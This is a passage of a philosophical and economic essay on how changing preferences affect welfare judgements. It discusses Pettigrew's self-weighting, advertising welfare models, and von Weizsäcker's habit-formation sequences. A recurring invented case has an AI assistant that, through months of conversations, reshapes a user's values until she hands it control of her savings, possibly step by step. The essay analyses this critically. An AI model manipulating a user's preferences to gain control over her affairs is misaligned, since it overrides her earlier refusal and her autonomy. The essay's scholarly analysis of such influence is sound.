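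Pettigrew can reply with the rule about shared values. In the book, a man called Fernando can commit part of his pension to charity, knowing that by the time he retires he will want the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money however badly his retired self would want it back. As the later self's wishes become more extreme, they move further from Fernando's present values, so the later self gets less weight. Pettigrew says this lower weight balances out the more extreme wishes.

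The two effects balance only if the later self's weight falls fast enough as the gap between the two selves' values for parenthood grows. The earlier self in Happy Parent can block the nudge only if that weight is no more than 4 divided by the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that the weight is 40 / (40 + gap). The original gap of 120 gives the later self a weight of 1/4, as before. If the gap grows to 1,200, the weight drops to about 3 per cent, but the global utility of adopting rises from 38 to nearly 47, so the nudge passes by a wider margin.

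Pettigrew could adopt a steeper rule that gives very extreme selves almost no weight, but an influencer who knew the rule could then aim for a moderate change. If parenthood would be worth 32 to the father, his later self would need more than 1/6 of the weight, which is a modest share for someone who will live with the decision for decades. A steeper rule would also penalise parents nobody had manipulated. If a woman freely chose motherhood and came to love it far more than she had imagined, her later self would count for very little, because her values would have changed as much as those of the father the government influenced.

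### Giving a self no weight

Another possible defence is to exclude the manipulated self. Pettigrew considers this for a person in an oppressive society who could try to change the society a little or learn to approve of it. If the person learned to approve, the world would satisfy their new values very well, so the average across selves might favour that choice. Pettigrew finds that intolerable and says we might wish to give zero weight to any self with impermissible values, such as one that has come to value oppression.

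That rule concerns what a self values, regardless of how it came to value it. A father who loves his child has permissible values, even if subliminal messages instilled them. The woman who wants the assistant to manage her savings doesn't value anything monstrous either. Pettigrew's grounds for exclusion don't cover either self, so both would keep their weight.

He could add a ground by giving no weight to values that somebody implanted by improper means. The aggregate standard would then contain a process standard, as Carter's theory of later consent did when she excluded "warped" preferences. In cases of manipulation, someone would have to decide whether the leaflet, the messages or the conversations were improper before calculating an average, and that decision would largely settle the case. If there are only two selves, excluding the later one leaves only the earlier one, so the judgment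 would follow the pre-change standard.

### Comparing two selves' numbers

All these calculations assume that a utility of 128 represents the same amount for the father as for the man he used to be. But utility scales have no natural unit, just as the same temperature can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If we divide all the father's numbers by 16, he still ranks every outcome and gamble as before, but parenthood is now worth 8 to him. The global utility of adopting falls to 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 8 = 8, which is less than 12, so the average no longer supports the nudge. Anyone who uses the average must therefore explain how to put both selves' utilities on one scale.

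Pettigrew considers several methods for putting the two selves' values on a common scale. Under the Zero-One Rule, each self's best possible outcome counts as 1 and its worst as 0. This would help with manufactured intensity, since nobody could push a value above 1. But it would hide what went wrong in Unhappy Parent. If the two lives were the only possible outcomes, both selves would rank parenthood best and score it 1, although the later self values it far less. Other methods match the selves' scales using something both value equally. For example, a mild toothache may matter about as much to a man after he becomes a father as it did before.

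In Pettigrew's defence, people and governments already make comparisons of this sort. A health service has to judge how much worse a year with kidney failure is than a year with well-controlled diabetes, though the patients with these conditions are different people with different values. Such judgements are rough, but they may be enough in Unhappy Parent, where the man goes from treasuring his life to barely valuing it. They are less useful in the savings case, where one point decides the result.

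### Whose weights, and when?

The weights can change because they depend on which self is deciding. The new father may give himself 3/4 and his former self 1/4. This doesn't change the verdict in Happy Parent, where the score for adopting rises to 98, or in Unhappy Parent, where it falls to 41. But it reverses the verdict in the savings case. Handing over control scores 5, while keeping it scores 5.5 if the earlier self gets 3/4 and 4.5 if the later self does. An influencer could exploit this by persuading the user that her former opinions deserve little respect, without changing her opinion of the savings.

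The natural reply is to use the weights the person had before the influence began. This fits Pettigrew's idea that the present self decides for all the others, since the earlier self is the one whose choice the government wants to steer. It also means that the earlier self decides how much the later self counts, so the average still depends partly on the pre-change standard.

Many people have never thought about how much weight their future selves deserve. A government that doesn't know what weights a person would choose could check whether the verdict is the same under any reasonable weights. With the numbers above, the nudge passes in Happy Parent and fails in Unhappy Parent as long as the present self has less than about 93 per cent of the weight, so a rough estimate would be enough. Where the verdict depends on the exact weights, a government that picked them itself would in effect be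 making the decision for him, so it seems better to leave him alone.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that the theory offers much guidance even to people deciding for themselves. In her reversal of Fernando's case, Fernanda wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows she will want to give that money to charity when she retires. Under the rule about shared values, she should favour her present self and commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to the later self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew can add moral quality to his list of considerations, but the theory then seems to fit almost any answer, depending on what one adds. Burri still recommends the book, because she believes no work in decision theory can ultimately do much better.

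This may be acceptable for Fernanda, who can decide for herself which considerations matter to her. But a government that adopted her suggestion about moral quality would have to decide which of its citizens' future selves had better values. It could then justify a nudge towards adoption by arguing that parents are less selfish than people without children. Thaler and Sunstein meant to leave that sort of judgement to the people themselves.

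Averages can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew gives the example of two friends deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be about the president or the city. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and one about the city at −5, and she is 75 per cent confident that it is about the president. Noni's values and probabilities are the other way round. Both value staying at home at 0. Each expects the film to be worth 1, so if we average their values for "seeing *Washington*", they should see it. But if we average their values for each kind of film separately, both averages are −1, so they should stay at home.

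Pettigrew accepts that his own rule faces a similar difficulty. He solves it by describing every outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of a person's selves would ever care about. "Adopting a child" is much too vague by that standard. A father may come to care a great deal about whether his child is shy or outgoing, or shares his sense of humour, and the official who drafts the leaflet can't know any of that.

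## Advertising judged by tastes before and after it

Averaging across selves requires someone to choose the weights. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, showed how economists can sometimes avoid this choice by judging a change in advertising first by people's tastes before it, then by their tastes after it, and checking whether the two judgments agree.

### Why changing tastes trouble welfare economics

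Welfare economists usually compare two outcomes by asking which one a person prefers and how much she would pay to get it. If advertising changes her tastes, her answers before and after the campaign differ, and the economist has to decide which to use. This has been known as the problem of variable tastes since at least 1953, when John Harsanyi published *Welfare economics of variable tastes*.

Many economists have avoided the subject. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, notes that the major economists of the nineteenth century wrote little or nothing about advertising. They were developing a theory of competitive markets in which consumers had fixed tastes and perfect information, and so had no reason to respond to advertisements. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Friedman's view that psychologists should study how wants form,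 while economists should work out what follows from whatever wants people have. Albert and Hahnel object that comparing how well different economic systems serve people depends largely on understanding how preferences form.

One possible solution is to ask people which tastes they would like to have. Voorhoeve uses "extended preferences" to mean preferences about both a person's situation and the kind of preferences she has in it. For example, someone might rather be a contented opera lover than a contented fan of game shows. Voorhoeve thinks a measure of welfare should reflect these preferences, because having the preferences one wants to have is centrally important in human life. But he finds that extended preferences, like second-order preferences, can change.

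### One campaign and two sets of tastes

Dixit and Norman use one fixed set of tastes to value what people get with and without the extra advertising, then repeat the valuation with the other set. They don't try to discover a person's real tastes.

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a drink that costs nothing to make. Demand is p = 10 − q, where p is the price and q is the number of barrels sold, so the firm has to lower its price by 1 to sell another barrel. It earns the most by selling 5 barrels at a price of 5, for a profit of 25. An advertising campaign then raises what buyers will pay for any barrel by 2, so demand becomes p = 12 − q. The firm now does best by selling 6 barrels at a price of 6, for a profit of 36. The campaign raises profit by 11 before its own cost is subtracted, so the firm will run it if it costs less than 11.

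The gain to buyers and the firm together is smaller than the firm's gain of 11. Of that 11, 5 comes from charging 1 more for each of the five barrels the firm was already selling, which only transfers money from the buyers to the firm. The other 6 is the price of the sixth barrel, the only extra output from the campaign. By the later tastes, the value of another barrel falls from 7 to 6 as sales rise from five barrels to six, so the sixth barrel is worth 6.5 on average. By the earlier tastes, it falls from 5 to 4, so the sixth barrel is worth 4.5.

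| Cost of the campaign | Does it pay the firm? | By the earlier tastes | By the later tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 4.5 | Yes | Worth the cost | Worth the cost |
| 4.5 to 6.5 | Yes | Wasteful | Worth the cost |
| 6.5 to 11 | Yes | Wasteful | Wasteful |
| More than 11 | No | Wasteful | Wasteful |

A campaign costing 8 therefore earns the firm 3 and wastes resources by either set of tastes.

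The same reasoning underlies Dixit and Norman's general result. When a small increase in advertising raises the price, the firm gains from the higher price on its existing sales, but that gain is only a transfer from its customers. So a small amount of such advertising can be profitable without benefiting society, even when judged by the later tastes and with the firm's profit included. They conclude that the market produces too much of it, and that the argument is stronger when several firms compete. According to Bagwell, the economist Braithwaite made part of this comparison in 1928, using the earlier tastes and considering only consumers.

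### What agreement between the tastes can settle

An official can judge whether the campaign costing 8 is wasteful without deciding whether the new taste for the drink is genuine. Her answer is the same whether she thinks advertising corrupts people or that the customer is always right. AI researchers have proposed a similar test for systems that can change what their users want.

The two sets of tastes can also agree about a small change when they disagree about the whole campaign. Suppose the firm chooses the size of its campaign, and that raising what buyers will pay by a costs it 1.5 × a². Its most profitable choice is a = 2, which costs 6. This campaign wastes 1.5 by the earlier tastes, because the barrel it produces is worth 4.5, but it produces a net gain of 0.5 by the later tastes.

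Suppose the firm trims the campaign from 2 to 1.9. It saves about 0.59 on advertising and sells a twentieth of a barrel less. Buyers lose about 0.30 judged by the later tastes and 0.20 judged by the earlier ones, so a slightly smaller campaign is better by both sets of tastes. A government that taxed advertising a little wouldn't have to choose between them, but one that could only ban or allow the campaign would have to.

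The user in the savings case faces a choice of the second kind. She either keeps control or hands it over, and her earlier and later selves disagree about which is better. But one can also ask whether the assistant's influence was worth the time it took. Suppose the time she spent on the eight months of conversation was worth 2 points to her at both dates. Handing over control after the conversations is then worth 5 − 2 = 3. Keeping control without ever having the conversations would be worth 6 by her earlier values and 4 by her later ones, so she is worse off by both.

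Her later self can accept this and still want to hand over control, since the evenings are gone whatever she does now. The agreement between her selves would show that the conversations weren't worth the evenings they took, but it wouldn't make her consent invalid. If she enjoyed the conversations as much as whatever she would otherwise have been doing, her selves would disagree again.

### What the fixed tastes leave out

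Fisher and McGowan (1979) raised the first objection in a short comment, *Advertising and Welfare*, and Dixit and Norman (1979) replied. As Bagwell presents the objection, buyers may value the social prestige that advertising gives a product. If so, the campaign improves every barrel they drink, including the five they would have bought anyway.

Each of those five barrels would then be worth 2 more, which adds 10 to the benefits. Neither column of the table includes this 10, because with fixed tastes the five barrels are worth the same with and without the campaign. With the 6.5 for the sixth barrel, the total is 16.5. The firm will still pay no more than 11, so it would turn down a campaign costing 14, even though the combined gain to the firm and its customers would exceed that cost. On this view the firm advertises too little.

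Agreement between the earlier and later tastes therefore settles the matter only for someone who already accepts that one set of tastes should value both outcomes. Fisher and McGowan's objection instead compares what the drink is worth to the earlier buyers, who haven't seen the campaign, with what it is worth to the later buyers, who have. Pettigrew's local utilities work in the same way, though in Unhappy Parent they counted against an option that both selves preferred.

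To compare the two groups of buyers, the calculation uses money as a common scale. If people will pay 12 for something they used to value at 10, it counts as 2 better. But Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that advertisements work just as well if they make people discontented with what they already own. A man who becomes ashamed of his old trainers will pay more for a new pair, and the calculation counts this as a benefit even if he was happier before he saw the advertisement.

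A second objection is about who gets the goods. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the result can fail when there is more than one consumer. In another invented example, a gallery can print as many copies of a poster as it likes at no cost. Ann would pay 10 and Ben would pay 4, so the gallery charges 10 and sells only to Ann. After an advertising campaign, Ann would still pay 10, but Ben would pay 25. The gallery now earns most by charging 25 and selling only to Ben.

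The seller sells one poster in both cases, so a calculation based on total sales shows no benefit from the campaign. But by the later tastes, the campaign has moved the poster from someone who values it at 10 to someone who values it at 25, a gain of 15 before the cost of the campaign. By the earlier tastes, the new buyer values it at only 4, so the same move is a loss of 6. Dixit and Norman assumed that consumption before the advertising was already distributed efficiently by people's later tastes. That holds in the drink example if the campaign raises everyone's valuation by the same amount, because the people who were keenest on the drink before are still the keenest afterwards.

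The result also depends on advertising raising the price. Bagwell finds only mixed evidence that it does in markets with several firms. Advertising can lower prices if it tells people where to find a cheaper product, or if higher sales allow a firm to produce more cheaply. Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), in *Advertising and Welfare*, derive a rule for a monopolist whose advertising changes tastes and has no effects on third parties. The firm advertises too much if advertising raises the price, too little if it lowers the price, and the right amount if the price stays the same. Dixit and Norman found that advertising in markets with several firms could be excessive even if it lowered the price, because each firm spends money on taking customers from the others.

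### When the two sets of tastes disagree

For a campaign costing between 4.5 and 6.5, we still have to choose between the earlier and later tastes. Tremblay and Tremblay base the choice on whether the advertising persuades or informs. If it only persuades, they use the earlier tastes, because they regard the extra willingness to pay as a product of persuasion or deception. If it informs people, they use the later tastes. Someone who learns from an advertisement that broccoli is good for her was already getting the health benefits when she ate it, so her earlier tastes undervalued it.

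That is a process standard, since which tastes count depends on how they changed. The broccoli example is the easier of the two, because her basic values needn't have changed if she always wanted to be healthy and has now learned how. The drink advertisement teaches nobody anything, and a buyer may know this, like the drink anyway and see no reason to apologise for it. Tremblay and Tremblay's rule would ignore his present liking for the drink and use his opinion of it from before the campaign. To defend this, they need a reason, beyond the fact that it changed his mind, why persuasion without information makes a taste count for less.

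### Tastes that never change

The choice between earlier and later tastes disappears if people's underlying tastes stay the same. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertising's main function was to create new desires. Stigler and Becker (1977) oppose him in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where they claim that it is neither necessary nor useful to say that advertising changes tastes.

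In their theory, people don't ultimately want the things they buy. They use them to produce what they do want, such as health, entertainment or prestige. Suppose a woman buys jewellery for prestige. If x is the amount of jewellery and g is the prestige that each piece provides, the prestige she gets is:

Z = g × x

A unit of prestige therefore costs her the price of the jewellery divided by g. If a necklace costs £100 and g is 1, prestige costs £100 a unit. A successful campaign might raise g to 1.25, and prestige then costs £80. She buys more of it, just as she would buy more petrol if it became cheaper. Alternatively, the jeweller can raise the price of the necklace to £125, which keeps the price of prestige at £100. People's desire for prestige has not changed, although an observer who sees them paying more for the same necklace concludes that their tastes have.

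On this theory, advertising can still harm the people who respond to it. Stigler and Becker say that advertising makes a household believe "correctly or incorrectly" that it is getting more of what it wants from the product. If the £125 necklace impresses people no more than it did before, the buyer has overpaid, even though her tastes never changed. The theory removes the need to choose between earlier and later tastes, but one still has to find out whether she got what she paid for.

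Becker and Murphy develop a related view in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993). They treat an advertisement as a complement to the product, so more of one makes the other more valuable, as with bread and butter. In their view, a person has a single stable ranking of combinations of goods and advertisements, called a "metautility function". The drink with its campaign and the drink without it are like two different products, and one set of tastes can compare them. This supports counting the extra 10 in the drink example.

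Becker and Murphy's theory doesn't imply that all advertising is good. People may dislike an advertisement and accept it only because it comes with a television programme. Becker and Murphy think several variables determine whether there is too much advertising or too little. Bagwell adds that the usual models leave out advertisements that people dislike and can't avoid, such as those on the side of a bus. If a firm can profit from those, it may well advertise too much.

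### What would decide between the views

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable. They think economists should judge the assumption by how useful its results are. Some of its predictions differ from those of the conventional theory, in which a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising. In their theory, a jeweller who competes with sellers of furs and large cars to supply prestige has a reason to advertise, and tougher competition may strengthen that reason.

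Confirming such predictions would show that the model explains well what firms and customers do. It would be weaker evidence about whether the customers are better off, because someone who thinks advertising makes people crave a necklace would also expect them to pay more for it.

A more direct test is to ask people in advance what they would pay to have the campaign or to prevent it. In the drink example, the buyers' surplus, meaning what the barrels are worth to them minus what they pay, is 12.5 without the campaign. On Becker and Murphy's view, the surplus rises to 18 with the campaign, even at the higher price, so fully informed buyers would pay up to 5.5 to have the campaign. Judged by their earlier tastes alone, the surplus falls to 6, and they would pay up to 6.5 to prevent the campaign. If people who understood how the campaign would affect them offered money to stop it, it would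 be hard to argue that the campaign gave them something they had wanted all along.

The savings case is nearly such a test, but nobody offered the user the package "talk every evening and then hand over control of her savings." If she has one stable ranking that covers both the conversations and the control of her savings, she should rank that package the same way in the first month as in the eighth. If she rejected it in the first month and welcomed it in the eighth, without having learned anything that explains the change, no single ranking would fit both answers. However, she only refused to hand over control as things then stood, which is consistent with stable tastes.

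Quiggin proposes a simpler test based on Becker and Murphy's own model. If advertising is a good, consumers will pay for it, and if it is a bad, somebody will have to pay or force them to take it. He concludes that most of what we think of as advertising is a bad. This is a fair point about television commercials, but it concerns the experience of watching them. A man may be bored by a watch commercial and still enjoy the admiration his watch attracts because other people have seen the commercial.

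Comparing ordinary shoppers with experts can also help when false beliefs may be shaping what people buy. If pharmacists, who know what is in the packet, buy cheap aspirin for themselves, that is some evidence that other people pay extra for a famous brand because they are misinformed. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, a study of this kind described in Chicago Policy Review's *The “Brand Premium”*, put the cost of consumer misinformation at $44 billion a year. But a shopper who learns that the two kinds of aspirin are identical and still wants the famous one has a taste for the brand, and the pharmacist's expertise doesn't show that the taste is mistaken.

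### Estimates that depend on the standard

Economists who try to measure the effects of real advertising have to make these choices explicitly. In *The Effects of Banning Advertising on Demand, Supply and Welfare*, Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2014) studied the British market for potato crisps, where brands often advertise with celebrities and say little about the product. They combined records of what people bought, both for home and to eat immediately, with figures on advertising spending, and used a model of shoppers and firms to simulate a ban on advertising.

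In the simulated advertising ban, people buy fewer crisps and switch to healthier varieties. Firms also lower their prices, which partly offsets the fall in sales. These predictions are the same whether advertising distorts people's choices or gives them something they value, but the effect on consumers' welfare differs. If people value advertising as a characteristic of the product, the ban makes them worse off, because losing it matters more to them than the lower prices. If advertising leads them to choose against their underlying preferences, the ban makes them better off, because they choose better and pay less.

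To estimate the second result, Dubois and colleagues needed to know what people would choose without advertising. They follow the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who argue that if an advertisement contains no information, we should judge welfare by the choices people make without it. This assumes that the advertising affected how people process information and didn't give them a taste they are entitled to keep. Dubois and colleagues let policymakers decide which view to take, and they also allow for intermediate views on which advertising partly distorts choices and is partly valuable.

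Counting the direct effect of advertising on welfare counted against a ban in the case of crisps, but it can also make advertising look worse. Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, estimated how meat advertising affected Australian consumers, both through prices and through its direct effect on how well off they were. Goddard (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, compared their results with an estimate by Dixit and Norman's method, which includes only the effect of the price change. Consumer losses under that method were less than a tenth as large. The larger losses found when the direct effect was included were enough to turn a net benefit for society into a net loss.

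Goddard also agrees with Alston and colleagues that studying one product at a time can mislead. If an advertisement leads a family with a fixed income to spend more on beef, the family has to spend less on something else. If chicken producers respond with their own campaign, much of the advertising may cancel out, and each industry will have paid to change the family's tastes while the family eats roughly what it did before.

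## Habits formed through small steps, each approved

Advertisers change people's tastes from outside, but people also change their own tastes by getting used to things, so each choice affects the tastes behind the next one. The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has long asked whether economists can still call any change an improvement when tastes shift in this way. His *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) gives an answer for an economy with two goods. His *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) extends that answer and compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

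Von Weizsäcker judges between the earlier and the later self indirectly, by looking at the small steps that could lead from one to the other. Suppose someone used to A refuses to switch to B, and someone used to B refuses to switch to A. The person at A might still accept a small change, get used to it, accept another, and eventually arrive at B. Von Weizsäcker calls this route an improvement sequence, and each step must be an improvement by the tastes the person holds when she takes it. If no such sequence leads from B back to A, he suggests that B is in a certain sense better.

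### From reading to gardening

In an invented example, a woman spends x hours a week reading and y hours gardening, and her utility is:

U = a·ln x + (1 − a)·ln y

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, so each extra hour of reading matters less to her than the last. The weight a measures how much she cares about reading. It adapts to her habits and settles at x/(x + y), the share of her free time she spends reading. As in von Weizsäcker's simplest model, her tastes adapt fully before she makes the next choice.

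She now reads for 8 hours a week and gardens for 2, so a is 0.8. A friend with an allotment wants more help. He offers to do an hour of her housework if she reads for 2 hours and gardens for 9, which would raise her total from 10 hours to 11. She values the proposed week at 0.99 and her present one at 1.80, so she refuses.

The friend then divides the same change into 24 steps. Each step replaces 15 minutes of reading with 17½ minutes of gardening, and he waits for her to get used to it before suggesting the next.

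| Steps taken | Hours reading and gardening | Weight on reading | Gain from the next step, by her current tastes | Value of this week, by her first tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.0018 | 1.802 |
| 1 | 7.75 and 2.29 | 0.77 | 0.0020 | 1.804 |
| 2 | 7.5 and 2.58 | 0.74 | 0.0022 | 1.802 |
| 12 | 5 and 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.0026 | 1.63 |
| 23 | 2.25 and 8.71 | 0.21 | 0.0020 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 2 and 9 | 0.18 | – | 0.99 |

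Each step is a small gain by her tastes at the time, so she accepts all 24. At the end she values her new week at 1.92 and her old one at 0.95, and she would refuse to go back. The steps have to be small. If the friend had used 12 equal steps, she would have turned down the first.

### Why she can't go round in a circle

The friend can't lead her back to where she started by the same method. Suppose he proposes a change from x and y to x′ and y′. She approves if a·ln(x′/x) + (1 − a)·ln(y′/y) is more than 0. Because the logarithm is concave, a weighted average of two logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the weighted average, so:

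0 < a·ln(x′/x) + (1 − a)·ln(y′/y) ≤ ln(a·x′/x + (1 − a)·y′/y) = ln((x′ + y′)/(x + y))

The last equality holds because a is x/(x + y), so a/x and (1 − a)/y both equal 1/(x + y). A logarithm is positive only for numbers above 1, so x′ + y′ is greater than x + y. Every step she approves therefore increases her total free time, so she can never return to a week she has already had.

Von Weizsäcker's general result is about what he calls adaptive preferences, which favour whatever a person already has. Preferences are adaptive if anyone who prefers B to A while used to A still prefers B once used to B. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also meet this condition, so the theory covers the standard case.

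Adaptive preferences alone don't rule out cycles. Suppose a person who is used to A ranks B first, then A, then C. Once used to B, she ranks C first, then B, then A, and once used to C, she ranks A first, then C, then B. These rankings are adaptive, yet she would prefer each step as she moved from A to B to C and back to A. Von Weizsäcker excludes such cases by assuming that preferences vary continuously, that more of everything is better, and that the indifference curves of two different tastes cross no more than once. With more than two goods he also needs to assume, roughly, that a detour can always be replaced by a more direct route. Under these assumptions he proves that adaptive preferences never allow an improvement sequence to return to its start.

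He also gives a shorter proof for cases in which we can compare utilities across tastes. Suppose any way of life is worth most to a person who is used to it. Then her utility rises when she accepts a step and can't fall as she gets used to it. This proof makes the result easy to grasp, but unlike the longer proof, it depends on the comparison between selves that caused trouble for Pettigrew's weighted average.

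The converse also holds, given some further assumptions about demand. Von Weizsäcker (2014) states in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* that improvement sequences are free of cycles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

### A taste for novelty

Now suppose the woman wants whatever she has been getting less of, so that a becomes y/(x + y). With 8 hours of reading and 2 of gardening, her weight on reading is 0.2. The friend offers her 2 hours of reading and 7 of gardening, and she accepts, by 1.70 to 0.97. Once she is used to that, her weight on reading rises to 0.78. He then offers 7 hours of reading and 1 of gardening, and she accepts again, by 1.51 to 0.97.

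She has approved both changes and now has an hour less of each activity than she began with. She would also have accepted a move from 2 and 7 back to 8 and 2, completing a cycle. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls such tastes "anti-adaptive" and notes that someone with them can be led around without any real improvement.

So her approval at each step is evidence of progress only if her tastes are adaptive. Von Weizsäcker thinks people's tastes generally are, and points to evidence that people who consumed more of something in the past tend to demand more of it now. Someone who wants fish after several days of meat isn't a counterexample, he argues, because one can measure her diet over a longer period. He also mentions that the kings of Prussia had to persuade or force their subjects to eat potatoes, but that the subjects preferred potatoes to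 other staples once they were used to them.

The potatoes are good evidence that tastes adapt, but they also show how easily adaptive tastes produce approval after the fact. Suppose somebody forced the reader in the first example, whose tastes follow her habits, to read for 2 hours and garden for 5. Her free time would fall from 10 hours to 7, yet once she was used to her new week, she would prefer it to her old one, by 1.35 to 1.09. Under the "thank-you" theory of psychiatric commitment, her later approval would justify the change. But no series of steps that she approved one by one could have taken her there, because her total hours would have had to fall. Approval at every step is therefore a more demanding test than approval at the end.

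Von Weizsäcker doesn't always keep to the stricter test. He praises "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce products that most people would have rejected in advance but approve of once they have them. He thinks that majorities tend to vote for the status quo and that such changes therefore need a market. Even if he is right, the people who come to approve of such a product are in the same position as the woman with 2 and 5. Their approval is weak evidence that the change was an improvement, unless they could also have made the change by steps they approved.

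### Reading welfare from long-run demand

Economists can't usually observe a chain of small approvals, but they can observe what people buy. Long-run demand is what a person buys at given prices once her tastes have settled. In von Weizsäcker's two-good example, if the relative price of one good rises by 1 per cent, the person at first buys about 0.5 per cent less of it relative to the other. If her tastes then adjust to her purchases once a month, the fall grows to 0.75 per cent, then 0.875 per cent, and approaches 1 per cent.

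Von Weizsäcker shows that if there are no cycles and a person's long-run demand doesn't depend on her initial tastes, a fixed function V fits that demand exactly as a utility function would. V also ranks every basket of goods she might have, because an approved chain leads from one basket to another if and only if the second has a higher V. In the reading and gardening example, total free time ranks her weeks this way.

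The economist Robert Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gave a counterexample to a conjecture in von Weizsäcker's 1971 paper that a long-run utility function exists. The later theorems require that improvement sequences never form a cycle, and Pollak's counterexample does not rule out this requirement. In *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, Pollak (1978) also objected to inferring people's welfare from their long-run demand, an objection that applies even where a long-run utility function exists.

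Suppose instead that reading is twice as habit-forming for the woman, so that a settles at 2x/(2x + y). By the same proof as before, every step she approves must now raise 2x + y. This sum is 18 for her original week and 13 for the week with 9 hours of gardening, so the friend can no longer lead her from reading to gardening by approved steps, but he could lead her from gardening to reading. Each self still prefers the week it is used to. The order of the two weeks has reversed only because one habit became stronger, which seems a poor reason to think reading is now better for her.

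Von Weizsäcker accepts that V isn't an ordinary utility function, although it looks like one. No self in the example ranks weeks by total free time alone. He adds what he calls the Improvement Axiom to get from the existence of an approved chain to a claim about welfare. Under this axiom, a person who starts from the same position with the same tastes prefers an improvement sequence to staying where she is, even though she knows her tastes will change along the way. She must also expect that such sequences aren't circular.

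He considers this a rather weak assumption, and it is plausible for someone whose income rises every year, but much less so for the woman with the allotment friend. The last column of the table shows that, by her first tastes, only the week after the first step is better than the one she began with. The second step leaves her slightly below her starting point, and each later step leaves her worse off still. At the outset, she prefers the whole sequence only if she is willing to let her later tastes judge most of it. The axiom assumes that she is, which is a large part of what she and the friend disagree about.

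### Choosing one's own outlook

In von Weizsäcker's theory, tastes follow consumption automatically. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose instead that people partly choose their preferences by adopting worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When someone considers adopting a new worldview, she values what would follow partly by her current worldview and partly by the one she would have:

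value = λ × (value by her current worldview) + (1 − λ) × (value by the worldview she would adopt)

The weight 1 − λ measures what Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility. The formula resembles Pettigrew's average, but it describes how people choose rather than how they ought to choose.

We can apply it to the savings case by treating the user's two sets of values as two worldviews. In the first month she could keep her worldview and her control, which is worth 6. She could instead adopt the later worldview and hand over control. Both worldviews value handing over control at 5, so this option is worth 5 whatever her flexibility. She wouldn't choose the change, so the fact that it happened suggests that something other than her own choice of outlook caused it. If the later worldview valued handing over control at 20, she would choose the change at any flexibility above 1/15, or about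 7 per cent.

People can also change their chosen worldview in steps. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues (2020) show that when one worldview makes every option more satisfying than a second worldview does, a farsighted person may move from the second to the first through a series of mixtures of the two. She keeps acting as before until the last shift, so someone watching only her behaviour would see no change for months and then an apparently sudden change of mind, roughly as an outsider would in the savings case.

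They also prove that a less farsighted person, who wrongly expects to keep each new worldview for good, never returns to one she has given up. She changes worldview only if the new one's favoured option will satisfy her more, once she holds that worldview, than her present one's favoured option satisfies her now. With a finite number of options, she must eventually stop. This resembles von Weizsäcker's result, but it may be less comforting than it sounds, because she moves towards whichever worldview is easiest to satisfy. Pettigrew gives extra weight to selves with similar values partly to prevent this.

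The earlier self is more involved when she chooses a change than when she approves a small step. In choosing a change, she considers who she will become and gives her present values some weight, whereas the woman who swaps 15 minutes of reading for 17½ minutes of gardening considers only the coming week.

### When somebody else picks the steps

If the woman had made the 24 changes herself, without noticing where they led, she would have been drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. But the friend knew from the beginning where the steps led, and von Weizsäcker's test leaves that knowledge out because it compares the present only with the past. He defends this restriction partly by arguing that the future is open and people can't fully foresee how their tastes will change. That defence is reasonable when nobody can foresee the change, but it doesn't help a friend who has planned all 24 steps and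 has already heard her refuse the result.

He can also choose among many end results. Another friend, who runs a book club and is equally willing to do housework, could lead her from the same starting point to 10 hours of reading and 1 of gardening. She would approve each of those steps too and be just as content at the end. Her approvals show that she gained an hour of free time either way, but like Mary's approval of her default health plan, they don't show which option suits her better.

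He doesn't have to offer her a whole hour, either. With 120 equal steps, he can bring her to 2 hours of reading and 8.1 of gardening in return for only six extra minutes of free time a week. The smaller the steps, the less free time he has to offer. If she later wanted to return to 8 hours of reading by steps she approved at the time, somebody would have to offer her more free time again.

One reply is that she could have stopped at any point. She knew what each step involved, nobody deceived her, and each week she was better off by the values she held at the time. Her first refusal doesn't cancel these agreements, just as a patient who turns down an operation can still agree to it later.

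This is a good reason to treat each agreement as valid permission for the step it covers. The friend may let her spend another 17½ minutes gardening, since she agreed to that, but she never agreed to the plan. Her 24 comparisons between neighbouring weeks don't add up to a comparison between the first week and the last, and the only time anyone put that comparison to her before her tastes changed, she said no.

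Her refusal should therefore count as evidence about the plan, but not as a permanent veto. The friend can't claim she wanted the result all along, and he can't use the Improvement Axiom on her behalf when he has reason to think it is false of her. He could have asked her: "If we do this a little at a time, you'll probably end up gardening for nine hours and liking it. Do you want to start?" She might have said yes, because she may only have disliked the idea of changing everything at once. If he didn't ask because he expected her to say no, her later approvals don't make up for his failure to ask.

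The assistant in the savings case could have proceeded in the same way. It might have asked the woman to let it pay one bill, then manage one account, then move small sums between funds, while she became a little less attached to control each time. Each yes would have permitted that task, but the assistant still would not have known whether she had wanted, when she refused in the first month, to become someone who no longer looks after her own money.

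## An AI assistant that can change what its user wants

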